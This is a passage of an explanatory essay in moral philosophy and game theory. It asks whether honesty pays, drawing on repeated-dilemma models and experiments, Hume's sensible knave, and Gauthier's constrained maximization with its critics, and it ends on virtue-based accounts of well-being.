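If there is at least an even chance of another round after each one, Rose can't gain by cheating. When that chance is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to her and cheating only 14. At the motorway garage, the chance is close to zero, so the mechanic does better by cheating.

This result depends on Bill never forgiving Rose. Suppose he goes back to sending caps after one week in which both keep theirs. Rose then gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 a week later, which is worth only 2δ to her today. Since δ is less than 1, cheating always leaves her better off.

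### The chance of discovery

It also relies on Bill knowing what she did. But parcels sometimes get lost, and Rose could say that hers did. Suppose for simplicity that Bill has a fixed chance of detecting this lie and never suspects her when she is honest. At a weight of 0.9, cheating once gains her 2. If Bill finds out, she loses 2 in every later week, which is worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 18, today. She therefore does better by cheating if the chance of discovery is below 2/18, or one in nine.

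| Weight on the next round | Loss if discovered | Cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 1 in 99 |

The thresholds are the same for someone who plans to cheat every week, if the chance of discovery is the same each time and old frauds stay hidden. Suppose Rose's weight is 0.9 and she has a 5% chance of discovery each week. If the swaps go on for long enough, Bill will almost certainly find out. Yet her expected total is about 37.6, compared with 30 for honesty. So even if cheats always get caught in the end, they may still expect to gain more than they would by being honest, depending on how soon they are caught and how much they then lose.

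Reputation can make the loss much larger. If Rose has similar arrangements with ten other people, and Bill would tell all of them, she risks 198 instead of 18, and cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in 99. A cheat may also lose out in other kinds of dealings. The mathematician Mohammad Salahshour built a model in which people play both a prisoner's dilemma and a second game where they need to coordinate with each other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Study shows how moral behavior pays off in the end* (2022), cooperating in the dilemma can be worthwhile because cooperators gain more in the second game than they lose in the first. A mathematical model can show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

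### Many equilibria, some of them unfair

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. When the weight is at least one half, it is an equilibrium for Rose and Bill both to follow grim trigger. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. It is also an equilibrium for both to keep their caps every week, since neither gains by being the only one to send.

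The folk theorem generalises this point. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of laboratory experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), states it roughly as follows: if the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure on their own. The payoffs don't have to be fair.

For example, suppose that Rose sends a cap every week, Bill sends one only every other week, and any departure from this pattern ends the swaps for good. At a weight of 0.9, the arrangement is worth about 39.5 to Bill and 15.8 to Rose. Rose would get 30 if Bill also sent a cap every week, but she gets at most 14 if she breaks the pattern. So she does better by accepting the unfair arrangement, and Bill has no selfish reason to offer her a better one. For the same reason, the two firms in the cartel may find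 it easy to keep overcharging their customers if they expect to go on dealing with each other for years.

The argument is weaker still for people who have little to fear from others. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* describes a society of a hundred men, each of whom can safely beat up anyone weaker, and a god who enforces every agreement they make. Someone proposes a ban on oppression. The strongest man has no reason to sign, because nobody can oppress him. Without the strongest man's signature, the second strongest has no reason to sign either, because he needed protection only from the strongest. The same reasoning applies to each man in turn, down to the second weakest.

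Hobbes would reply that nobody is that strong, since even the strongest man needs allies. The essay allows for something similar near its end, when it suggests that weaker people may gang up on a king. So whether a powerful person has a selfish reason to treat weaker people well depends on whether the weaker people can organise.

### What people do in repeated dilemmas

The best-known evidence comes from two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Participants submitted strategies that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other on a computer. Fourteen game theorists entered the first tournament. The second had 62 entries, some from readers of computer magazines. In the second tournament, each round of a game had a 99.65% chance of being followed by another.

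Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both times. It can never score more than its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it did well with other cooperative strategies, while the more aggressive entries did badly against each other.

Tit for tat showed that a strategy can be decent and still win, but its success depended on the other strategies entered. If the others had always defected, it would have lost a little in every match. The matches were also long, and every move was visible, so the tournaments didn't test whether it pays to cheat in secret.

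In a typical laboratory experiment, two participants play a game for money, and after each round a random draw decides whether they play another. When the game ends, each starts a new game with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. By the seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was not.

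With experience, people learn to cooperate more when they are likely to meet again and less when they aren't. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth.

Still, about half of the participants defected even when cooperation was an equilibrium, probably in part because they didn't know what their partners would do. The threshold of one half in the cap example assumes that Rose is sure Bill is following grim trigger. If she thinks he is just as likely to keep his cap every week, she needs a weight of at least 0.6. At a weight of 0.9, she should send her cap even if there is only a 1 in 17 chance that he is following grim trigger. In the pooled data, 56% of participants cooperated by the seventh game when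 cooperating was worthwhile against a partner equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect, compared with 16% when it wasn't.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which participants could send each other messages before playing. In one setting, messages raised ongoing cooperation from below 1% to 80%. In another, where the incentives to cooperate were too weak, messages did not produce lasting cooperation. Talking seems to help people cooperate only when cooperation is already in their interest.

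*Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment that removed uncertainty about the other player's strategy by having participants play against a robot that they knew followed grim trigger. They should therefore have cooperated whenever the continuation probability was above one half. First-round cooperation rose strongly with that probability. Since a robot has no welfare to care about, this is good evidence that the prospect of future gains is enough to motivate cooperation.

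Being good at reasoning may not help people find the cooperative outcome. Gill and Rosokha studied 394 students who each played 25 games with a continuation probability of 0.75 (*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, 2026). Before each game, the students chose a complete strategy from a list of ten, and in the first and last games they also reported what they expected others to choose. Both full cooperation and full defection were equilibria, so a clever student who expected everyone else to defect would defect too. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to think a step further about what others would do, but they were no more likely to cooperate.

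These expectations depend partly on luck. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021) found that how long people's early games happened to last substantially affected how much they cooperated later. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people are 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner did so, even though they are usually playing someone new. So people who believe that honesty benefits them, or that it doesn't, may be generalising from a few early experiences.

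The experimenters set the payoffs and the probability that play would continue. Their results support the claim that people can keep up cooperation, and earn more by it, when they are likely to meet again and can see what the other did. The experiments didn't measure how often ordinary life meets those conditions.

In some experiments, participants could not be sure what their partners had done. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a design in which each choice had a one in eight chance of being switched to the opposite. Cooperation survived, but people became more lenient, for instance waiting for two or three bad results in a row before they retaliated. This protects honest people from punishment for accidents, but it also lets others cheat sometimes without being punished. If Bill stops sending caps only after two of Rose's fail to arrive in a row, she can keep every second cap, and that alone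 will never make him stop.

### Strangers and last rounds

If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both should defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people don't reason that far back. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that initial cooperation in games of fixed length depends on the parameters of the game, whereas the theory predicts none. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation in the last round always drops close to zero.

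Other experiments suggest the same motive. Reuben and Suetens, whose work Dal Bó and Fréchette review, let participants choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Participants were more likely to defect if it was the last. Few cooperated in the last round, even when they knew their partner was cooperating then. When other researchers asked participants why they cooperated in repeated games, most said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

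This supports the claim that cooperation often pays, since people who are trying to earn more choose it. But it also suggests that many of them would cheat if they were sure they wouldn't meet again. Some people do cooperate in one-shot games. The rules of the game guarantee that they earn less money than they would have by defecting, so their behaviour can't show that honesty pays. At most, it suggests that they care about something besides the money.

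People in large societies often deal with strangers, which makes it harder to punish cheats. In theory, a small group can still sustain cooperation if everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, because the defection eventually spreads back to whoever started it. In another experiment in the survey, Duffy and Ochs tested this with groups of six and fourteen people who met at random and anonymously, with a 90% chance of another round. After a little experience, cooperation fell to roughly the level expected in one-shot games, whereas it rose slightly among people who kept the same partner.

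Information can partly make up for anonymity. Cooperation increased significantly when Duffy and Ochs told participants the average payoff in their new partner's previous match, but not when participants learned only the partner's last action. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) likewise emphasises that cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are available. Customer reviews, credit records and gossip make it more likely that someone who cheats a stranger will suffer for it later. Hobbes's reply is weak when no such information reaches the next partner.

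### Do responsible firms earn more?

The argument should apply particularly well to firms, since they have reputations to protect and many expect to exist for decades. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, combined 251 studies of the relation between firms' social and financial performance. The average correlation was positive but small, at 0.13 (the median was 0.09), which means that one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

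The direction of causation is also unclear. Responsible behaviour may attract customers and good employees, but profitable firms can also better afford to give money away. And social performance includes charitable donations and environmental policy, so a firm could score well on it while misleading its customers.

The results are generally weak, but Margolis and colleagues found that firms do suffer financially when their misdeeds come to light, as the reputation argument predicts. But studies of revealed misdeeds cannot include the firms that were never caught, and without those firms we can't tell whether cheating was a bad bet. A firm's profit is also not the same as the self-interest of the people who run it. A manager who hides a defect may collect a bonus and retire before anyone discovers it.

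### When cheating is safe

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges' ring, which can make its wearer invisible. A shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges in this version, finds the ring and uses it to seduce the queen of Lydia, kill the king and take the throne. This is the limiting case, in which the chance of discovery is zero, so the shepherd gains by cheating however much weight he gives to the future.

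Glaucon then makes the test harder by asking Socrates to compare a completely unjust man who is thought to be just with a just man who is thought to be unjust and is tortured for it. Every argument from reputation favours the unjust man. If the reason to be honest is that other people reward it, then one only has reason to appear honest. Plato answers that injustice harms the unjust man himself, whether or not anyone finds out.

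A defender of the weak claim can reply that no such rings exist, and that a policy should suit the world we live in. This is a fair reply to Glaucon, but it doesn't answer David Hume's "sensible knave", who has no magical powers. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume grants that honesty may be the best policy as a general rule. The knave agrees and is honest nearly all the time, but he thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions."

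The knave is a problem for the weak claim because he also has a lifelong policy. Honesty is a better policy than constant fraud, but he proposes to be honest except when cheating is safe. If he could always recognise the safe cases, his policy would bring him more material gain than honesty. Even if he sometimes misjudges, with the payoffs in the cap example and a weight of 0.9, he comes out ahead as long as others discover fewer than one in nine of the frauds he thinks are safe.

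Hume admits that it will be difficult to find an answer that satisfies someone who thinks this reasoning needs one. But he offers several considerations, one of which is that knaves overreach. They intend to cheat in moderation and in secret, but then they give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good.

The best argument against the knave on his own terms is that people who want money are not impartial judges of whether a fraud is safe. If the knave thinks the risk is 5% when it is really 15%, each fraud gains him 2 but costs him 2.7 on average, so he would do better to be honest. Anyone who doubts their own judgement about such risks has a selfish reason to adopt a strict rule against cheating. But some cases don't require much judgement. The mechanic at the motorway garage can be fairly sure that a customer from three hundred kilometres away won't come back, and a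 person who finds an unmarked envelope of cash on an empty road can be even surer of not being caught.

Hume also argues that successful knaves are the greatest dupes, because they have given up a character they could be content with for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The best pleasures, such as conversation, study, health and peaceful reflection on one's own conduct, cost almost nothing. This is partly true, since many cheats already have enough. But a knave can enjoy conversation and good health too, and may need the money for something more important than luxuries, such as an operation for his daughter.

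That leaves peaceful reflection on one's own conduct, which the knave lacks only if his conduct bothers him. Hume thinks honest people have an aversion to treachery that no profit could outweigh. The payoffs in the table are wrong for such people because they leave out how bad cheating would make them feel. With that included, honesty may well be best for them even when nobody would find out. But Hume concedes that a man without this aversion has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and that we can expect him to act accordingly.

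## Whether it pays to be someone who keeps agreements

Hume had no argument to offer a knave who feels no aversion to treachery, and in 1967 Gauthier thought nobody else had one either. His "Morality and Advantage" begins with the truism that we would all be worse off if people replaced morality with prudence, even the most enlightened prudence. If so, morality must benefit people in some way that prudence cannot. Gauthier therefore described morality as a system that leaves everyone better off but demands real losses from some people.

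He named two baselines for "better off". Each person must do better than with no system, and better than with a similar system that never requires anyone to act at their own loss. The promise to swap caps passes both tests. Rose and Bill get 3 each if they keep it and 1 each if they never make it. They also get 1 each if they promise to send a cap only when sending is better for the sender, because it never is.

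Gauthier concluded from this, to his surprise, that nobody ever gains by being moral. An honest person among cheats loses, and an honest person among honest people also does worse than they would by cheating, as long as their conduct doesn't affect anyone else's. So self-interest gives Rose a reason to prefer a world where everyone is moral to one where nobody is, but no reason to be moral herself. Gauthier inferred that there is no non-moral reason to be moral.

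The same paper hints at a way out. Suppose that one of two nations that have agreed to disarm unexpectedly invents a missile defence, which it could install in secret. It would now do better if both nations broke the pact than if both kept it. A nation that keeps agreements only while it benefits from having them would rearm. A nation that is trustworthy in Gauthier's sense would go on disarming, even at a loss, because it expected to gain when it made the pact. But trustworthy parties can make agreements that others can't. For example, a builder and a customer who fix a price before anyone knows how hard the ground is must each rely on the other to honour it if the digging goes badly. So a party may gain overall from being trustworthy, even if it loses by some of the acts this requires.

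### Choosing a disposition

*The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983) repeats Gauthier's earlier conclusion and adds, "I was wrong." These lectures set out the main argument of the book he was then finishing. Gauthier first gives the egoist a good defence, which is that an egoist always makes the best reply to what he expects others to do. If the egoist and Bill both keep their caps and get 1 each, the egoist could not have done better by choosing differently, so he is the victim of Bill's choice, not his own.

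Gauthier answers that how a person chooses affects which opportunities he gets. If other people can tell that he will cheat, they won't make agreements with him, or will cheat him first. The egoist makes the most of his opportunities, but he has worse ones than someone others can trust.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) names the two characters. A straightforward maximizer is disposed always to maximize his own utility. A constrained maximizer is disposed to forgo this to carry out a fair arrangement that benefits everyone in it, provided she expects the others to carry it out too. She keeps to her cap if she expects Bill to keep to his.

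Gauthier's argument applies even to a person who will face such a choice only once in her life, whereas the argument against Hobbes's Foole needs repeated play. If she and her partner can reliably tell which kind of maximizer the other is, then as a constrained maximizer she gets 3 with a partner of the same kind and 1 with a straightforward maximizer. As a straightforward maximizer she would get 1 with either. Similarly, if drivers could see at a glance whether the mechanic beside the motorway was honest, a dishonest mechanic would lose the customer before he had a chance to overcharge.

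The problem also arises in larger groups. Gauthier describes a community of ten in which each member can pay $5 for something worth $1 to every member. If all ten pay, each gets $10 of benefit for $5. But whatever the others do, each member saves $5 by not paying and loses only $1 of benefit. Ten constrained maximizers would all pay if they recognised one another, but that is difficult. If each judgement is right nine times in ten and independent of the rest, a member has only a 39% chance of being right about all nine of the others.

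An egoist will ask why he shouldn't just pretend to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier grants that pretending may sometimes be the best policy, but denies that it must always be, since other people may be too good at detecting it or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. He calls this an empirical matter.

### How well people must read each other

We can work out how accurately people need to judge each other. Suppose a person gets 1 for defecting while the other cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating while the other defects. People meet at random, and a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one, and so cooperates while he defects. In all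 other cases both defect.

Both characters can count on 1/3. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 whenever she cooperates with one of her own kind, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximizer takes her in, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is therefore

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever he takes in a constrained maximizer, so his expected payoff is

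1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first is larger when rp > (1 − r)q + 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

Suppose p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and q is the chance that a constrained maximizer is exploited when she meets a straightforward maximizer. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than straightforward maximizers only if p is more than three times q. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, the constrained maximizer expects a payoff of about 0.42 and the straightforward maximizer 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximizer does better, with an expected payoff of 0.43 against 0.38.

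| Share of constrained maximizers | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 times q |
| 1 in 4 | 5 times q |
| 1 in 2 | 3 times q |
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 times q |
| Nearly everyone | 2 times q |

This calculation leaves out the chance that one constrained maximizer trusts another who does not trust her back. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. It makes little difference with the payoffs used here, because cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1/3 and raises the other person's by 2/3. If each person judges independently, the condition has the same form, but p is now the chance that a constrained maximizer trusts another one, whether or not the trust is mutual.

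In his other, more serious criticism, Franssen argues that the reasoning applies only to one person who chooses a disposition on entering a population of people who already follow fixed rules. If p is four times q, for example, constraint is the better choice when more than a third of the others are constrained, and the worse choice when fewer are. If everyone is choosing at once, nobody knows whether more than a third will be constrained. A population of only straightforward maximizers is stable, because a lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and will sometimes trust the wrong person. Self-interest may lead people to stay constrained in a society where most people already are, but it doesn't give them a way to bring about such a society.

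People also can't adopt a character at will. *Morals by Convention* (Chiotis 2012) objects that Gauthier never explains how rational agents come to internalise the disposition to keep agreements. It proposes that social conventions grow out of repeated dealings, support this disposition and spread information about who has it. This account is more realistic, but it gives up some of what made Gauthier's argument distinctive, because it depends largely on reputation and repetition.

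### Emotions as evidence of character

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that people keep agreements because of emotions they did not choose. Someone who feels sick at the thought of cheating a partner will be honest even when cheating is safe. These emotions also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake, so others can recognize honest people and prefer to deal with them. Honest people may therefore do well, although that is not why they are honest. Frank expected some cheats to remain, because if nearly everyone were honest, people would stop checking and the few cheats left would prosper.

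Frank's honest person, like those Hume described but unlike Gauthier's, may not be giving up anything by keeping her word. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, makes a similar point against Gauthier. If a person simply wants to keep agreements and others can see this, she will get the benefits of cooperation while maximizing the satisfaction of her own preferences, so there is no need for a new theory of rational choice. But Darwall adds that this won't work for someone guided by what makes her whole life go best. She may badly want to keep a promise today and still conclude that her life would go better if she broke it. Anyone who knows that she reasons this way will hesitate to trust her.

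*The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested how well people can predict who will cooperate. Groups of three talked for half an hour. Each participant then chose in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two in a single prisoner's dilemma, and predicted what each of them would choose. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81% of the time. Predictions of defection were right about 57% of the time, while random guesses of defection would have been right about 26% of the time.

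So half an hour of conversation helped participants predict who would cooperate, but probably not well enough to satisfy the condition above. These figures imply that they expected cooperation from roughly nine in ten of the people who cooperated and six in ten of those who didn't, a ratio of 1.5. With 74% of the population cooperating, the condition requires a ratio of about 2.4.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, though. In the example, cooperation gives the other person twice what the cooperator gives up. At the accuracy in the experiment, constraint would become the better disposition if the other person gained nearly four times what the cooperator gave up. Some cooperation has a ratio that high, such as giving a stranger directions or returning a lost passport. It is also somewhat unclear what the participants were detecting, because those who defected need not have been straightforward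 maximizers. A constrained maximizer also defects when she expects her partner to.

People do much worse when they have less information. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). The judges correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If people were no better than this at recognising constrained maximizers, and half the population were constrained, constraint would benefit a person only if cooperating gave the other person at least about fourteen times what the cooperator gave up.

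Most of these judges were watching strangers who had little at stake, and deceiving a colleague or a spouse for years is harder. But people who have known each other that long can usually also punish each other, so ordinary reputation already gives them a reason to be honest. Gauthier's argument was supposed to cover cases where reputation gives no such reason, because people meet only once and have little to judge each other by. The evidence is least favourable to his argument in these cases.

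### The bargain and the baseline

A constrained maximizer keeps only fair arrangements, so Gauthier has to say which arrangements are fair. In the lectures, he treats moral principles as the result of an imaginary bargain. The bargainers know their own talents and interests, unlike the people John Rawls imagined choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know who they were. But they can bargain only with their natural assets, not with advantages an existing society has given them. They are also equally rational, so nobody gets more by being the tougher negotiator. Gauthier argues that in these circumstances no one can expect others to accept terms worse than the worst she would accept herself.

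The book turns this into a rule called minimax relative concession. A person's relative concession is the share of her greatest possible gain that she gives up, and the rule is to make the largest such share as small as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* equivalently describes the rule as maximizing the smallest proportionate gain.

This rule settles some of the disputes that Rand's principles left open. A seller who values a bicycle at 60 and a buyer who values it at 100 could each gain at most 40, so the rule sets the price at 80 and each gives up half of that possible gain. Other cases are less clear. Suppose that a joint project could bring Ann up to 60 or Ben up to 30, and that each unit for Ben means two fewer for Ann. The rule gives Ann 30 and Ben 15, half of the most each could have gained. Ben might reply that they could have 20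 each and that he shouldn't get less just because he had less to gain, and this reply isn't obviously irrational.

The result also depends on what each party would have without a deal, and a party can improve its own position by force. Suppose Rose and Bill each make 10 a year with their own tools. Bill steals Rose's tools, which brings him another 3 a year and leaves her with 2. He then offers to return them for an annual fee that divides the gain from their return equally.

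| | Rose | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Each has their own tools | 10 | 10 |
| Bill has taken Rose's tools | 2 | 13 |
| Bill returns them for a fee | 4.5 | 15.5 |

This is a win-win outcome compared with the second row, and Gauthier's rule would recommend it if the bargaining started there. To prevent this, Gauthier adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that people may not better their own position by worsening someone else's, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. The condition compares how each person fares with how they would have fared in the other's absence. Without Bill, Rose would have had 10, so the bargaining has to start from the first row, and Bill has nothing to sell. The condition is fairly weak in other respects. Someone who walks past a drowning stranger does not violate it, because the stranger is no worse off than if nobody had come by.

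Gauthier argues that a self-interested Bill would accept this condition because people who comply with terms based on past coercion invite others to coerce them, so rational people will be disposed to refuse such terms. Rose has a reason to become known as someone who never pays for the return of stolen goods, but Bill has a similar reason to become known as someone who never gives them back for free. If he gets his reputation first, Rose must choose between 2 and 4.5. Self-interest therefore explains why each would like the other to give way, but not why Bill should be the one to do it.

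Another problem is that nobody ever took part in Gauthier's bargain. Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to Rawls in 1973, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Dworkin imagined that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to buy it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a person who would have agreed to certain principles before knowing how society would treat her has not agreed to them.

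Gauthier could say that the bargain describes the terms on which rational people will cooperate, rather than binding them as a signed contract would, and that someone who won't accept those terms will find no partners. But people choose partners from the alternatives they actually have, and Rose might accept 4.5 because she needs to eat. In 2013 he also argued that living by the terms people would have agreed to makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible. That is an attractive ideal, but a person who cares only about her own life has no particular reason to share it.

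### From having the disposition to acting on it

Suppose, however, that Rose has made a real and fair agreement with Bill, who can read her perfectly and has sent his cap because he saw that she would send hers. Now that his cap has arrived, she already has the benefit of being a constrained maximizer. She can send her cap and end up with 3, or keep both caps and end up with 5.

Gauthier thinks she should send hers. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* presents Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this gives one the highest utility one can get in dealing with them. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

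In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejected the second step. As Darwall explains, Parfit grants that people who always do what is best for themselves may do worse than people who are disposed to keep agreements. On the theory that it is rational to do what is best for oneself, it can therefore be rational to acquire that disposition but irrational to act on it. This is not a contradiction, because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts.

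Parfit supports this with a case from Thomas Schelling. Someone is about to use a threat to extort something valuable from you, and the threat will work only if you are rational enough to respond to it. You have a drug that will briefly make you behave at random. Taking the drug is rational because it makes threats against you useless, but what you do under its influence is not rational.

Gauthier can accept this. In Darwall's account, he claims that if a fully rational person is disposed to choose by a certain principle, acting on that principle is also rational. Someone on Schelling's drug is not acting on any principle. Gauthier also sets aside rules that are useful only because people reason badly. If the knave tends to underestimate his risk of discovery, he may do best to follow a strict rule against fraud, but this doesn't make it irrational for someone who judges the risk better to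 commit a fraud that really is safe.

A simple case gets around the first restriction. Suppose a millionaire pays Rose €10,000 to take a pill that will give her a rule for one day, which is to throw her phone into the nearest river whenever she hears a church bell. She gets the money as soon as she swallows the pill. That evening, she hears a bell. It was rational to acquire the rule, but it is hard to believe that it is now rational to throw the phone away. If she had refused the offer, nobody would think she ought to throw the phone away just because she should have taken the pill.

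A defender of Gauthier might say that this is unlike a promise, because the millionaire paid for the pill and didn't care what Rose did afterwards, whereas Bill sent his cap only because he foresaw that she would send hers. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is closer to a promise. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, but if you know that you will have no reason to once the money is yours, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Gauthier thinks that you can form the intention, because drinking the toxin is rational if it was rational to intend to drink it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that rationality does not carry over from the intention to the act. On that view, someone who is rational, and aware of being so, cannot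 get the fortune.

Parfit has a more general objection to the theory that people should always do what is best for themselves. If the theory is true, Rose should keep both caps. If it is false, it gives no reason to become a constrained maximizer. Gauthier's best reply is that he starts from what a rational person is like, rather than from a theory of acts, and counts an act as rational if it comes from such a person's dispositions.

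Darwall thinks this avoids the objection but creates another difficulty. Gauthier judges whether a person is rational by how much utility her dispositions bring her. If utility is what matters in the end, he needs to explain why we should use it to judge dispositions but not to judge acts directly. Kant could give priority to character because he did not define good character by its results. Gauthier does, so he can't use Kant's answer.

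Edward McClennen defended a related view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), but he wrote about plans instead of dispositions. Suppose Bill will send his cap only if he sees that Rose really plans to send hers afterwards. If Rose is what McClennen calls a sophisticated chooser, she foresees that she would keep both caps once Bill's arrived, so she can't sincerely plan to send hers, and she gets 1. If she is a resolute chooser, she makes the plan because it is the best one available to her, carries it out for that reason, and gets 3. McClennen argues that the resolute chooser does better by standards that the sophisticated chooser accepts. It would be odd to call the sophisticated chooser more rational when her way of reasoning leaves her 2 worse off every time.

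This is a good reason to want to be resolute, but once Bill's cap has arrived, Rose could still get 5 and she takes 3. If the payoffs measure how well her life goes, she makes a sacrifice, whether or not we call it rational. Gauthier himself holds that the constrained maximizer accepts real disadvantages. His argument, if it works, therefore supports the weak no-conflict claim, on which being moral is in a person's interest as a lifelong policy. But it counts against the strong claim, because it depends on morality sometimes requiring acts that are bad for the person who does them.

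Threats are a problem for both philosophers. A person who is certain to take revenge, however much it harms him, may benefit because nobody dares to provoke him. But if someone does, he has to ruin himself for nothing. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, while Gauthier at first accepted it as rational. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier instead held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if one then does better than if one had never made it. By this test, Rose can rationally keep her promise, since she gets 3 and would have had 1 without it, and the failed avenger no longer has to ruin himself. But Rose should still throw her phone in the river, because she is €10,000 richer than if she had never taken the pill. The nation with the new missile defence would also be free to break its pact, although Gauthier had said in 1967 that a moral party would keep it.

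## Whether helping others is part of one's own good

In most of the arguments for honesty so far, the reward comes from other people, though Hume's appeal to peaceful reflection was an exception. Some philosophers go further and think that people who look only for rewards from others have too narrow an idea of what is good for a person. If helping someone is itself part of a good life, it can be in the helper's interest even when nobody repays her.

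A hard case for this view is someone who takes a great risk for a stranger. Suppose a refugee asks Marta, who lives on a farm in an occupied country, to hide him until the war ends. If the police find him, they will shoot her. She could safely send him away and nobody would ever know, but she hides him. Whether this is in her interest depends partly on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that.

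### Pleasure, desire and objective lists

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad. On this view, Marta's fear counts against hiding the refugee, while any pride she will feel afterwards and the guilt she will avoid count in favour. Suppose we score each year of her life by its pleasantness, with 0 for a year no better than being dead. If she sends him away, guilt makes each remaining year worth 6. If she hides him and survives, each is worth 8, but if the police find him, she loses them all. Leaving out the fear, hiding him is the better bet for her if the chance of discovery is below one in four, since three quarters of 8 is 6. For a neighbour who would forget the refugee within a week, and whose years would then be worth 7, hiding him is the better bet only if the chance is below one in eight. So on hedonism, the less a person would mind turning a refugee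 away, the less self-interested reason she has to take him in.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the facts. If Marta wants the refugee to live more than she wants anything else, hiding him is in her interest. The theory then implies that even if the police shoot her while he escapes, things have gone well for her on balance, which is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore finds desire theories most plausible when they count only a person's desires about herself. On that version, Marta's wish to reach old age still counts toward her good, but her wish for the refugee to survive does not.

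On an objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. *The Reward of Virtue* (Stoner 2011) cites as an example Martha Nussbaum's list of ten items, which includes life, bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with other people. Marta risks her life and health. Whether she gains anything comparable depends on what else belongs on the list, and philosophers since Plato have argued that moral virtue does.

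### Virtue as part of a good life

*Egoism and altruism* (Kraut 1998) describes a form of egoism that flourished in the ancient world, which holds that a person's good consists largely or exclusively in acting virtuously. Someone who holds this view can advise people to pursue their own interest without advising them to exploit anyone. In the *Republic*, Plato compares justice to health. He argues that reason governs a just person's appetites, while an unjust person's soul is in disorder, and that wealth cannot make up for this disorder, just as it cannot make up for a ruined body.

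Aristotle starts from the idea that a virtue makes a thing function well. The virtue of an eye makes it see well, and the virtue of a horse makes it good at galloping and at standing steady in battle. Human virtues likewise make a person good at living a human life, and she flourishes by exercising them. Aristotle accepts what this implies for people like Marta. He calls the good person a lover of self, and thinks that someone who dies for others chooses one great and fine action over many small ones.

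Philippa Foot gave this argument a modern form in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep roots because it is too tall and heavy to bend like a reed, and an oak with shallow roots is defective whatever anyone thinks of it. Foot held that people need the virtues in a similar way, because they depend on each other's help and promises.

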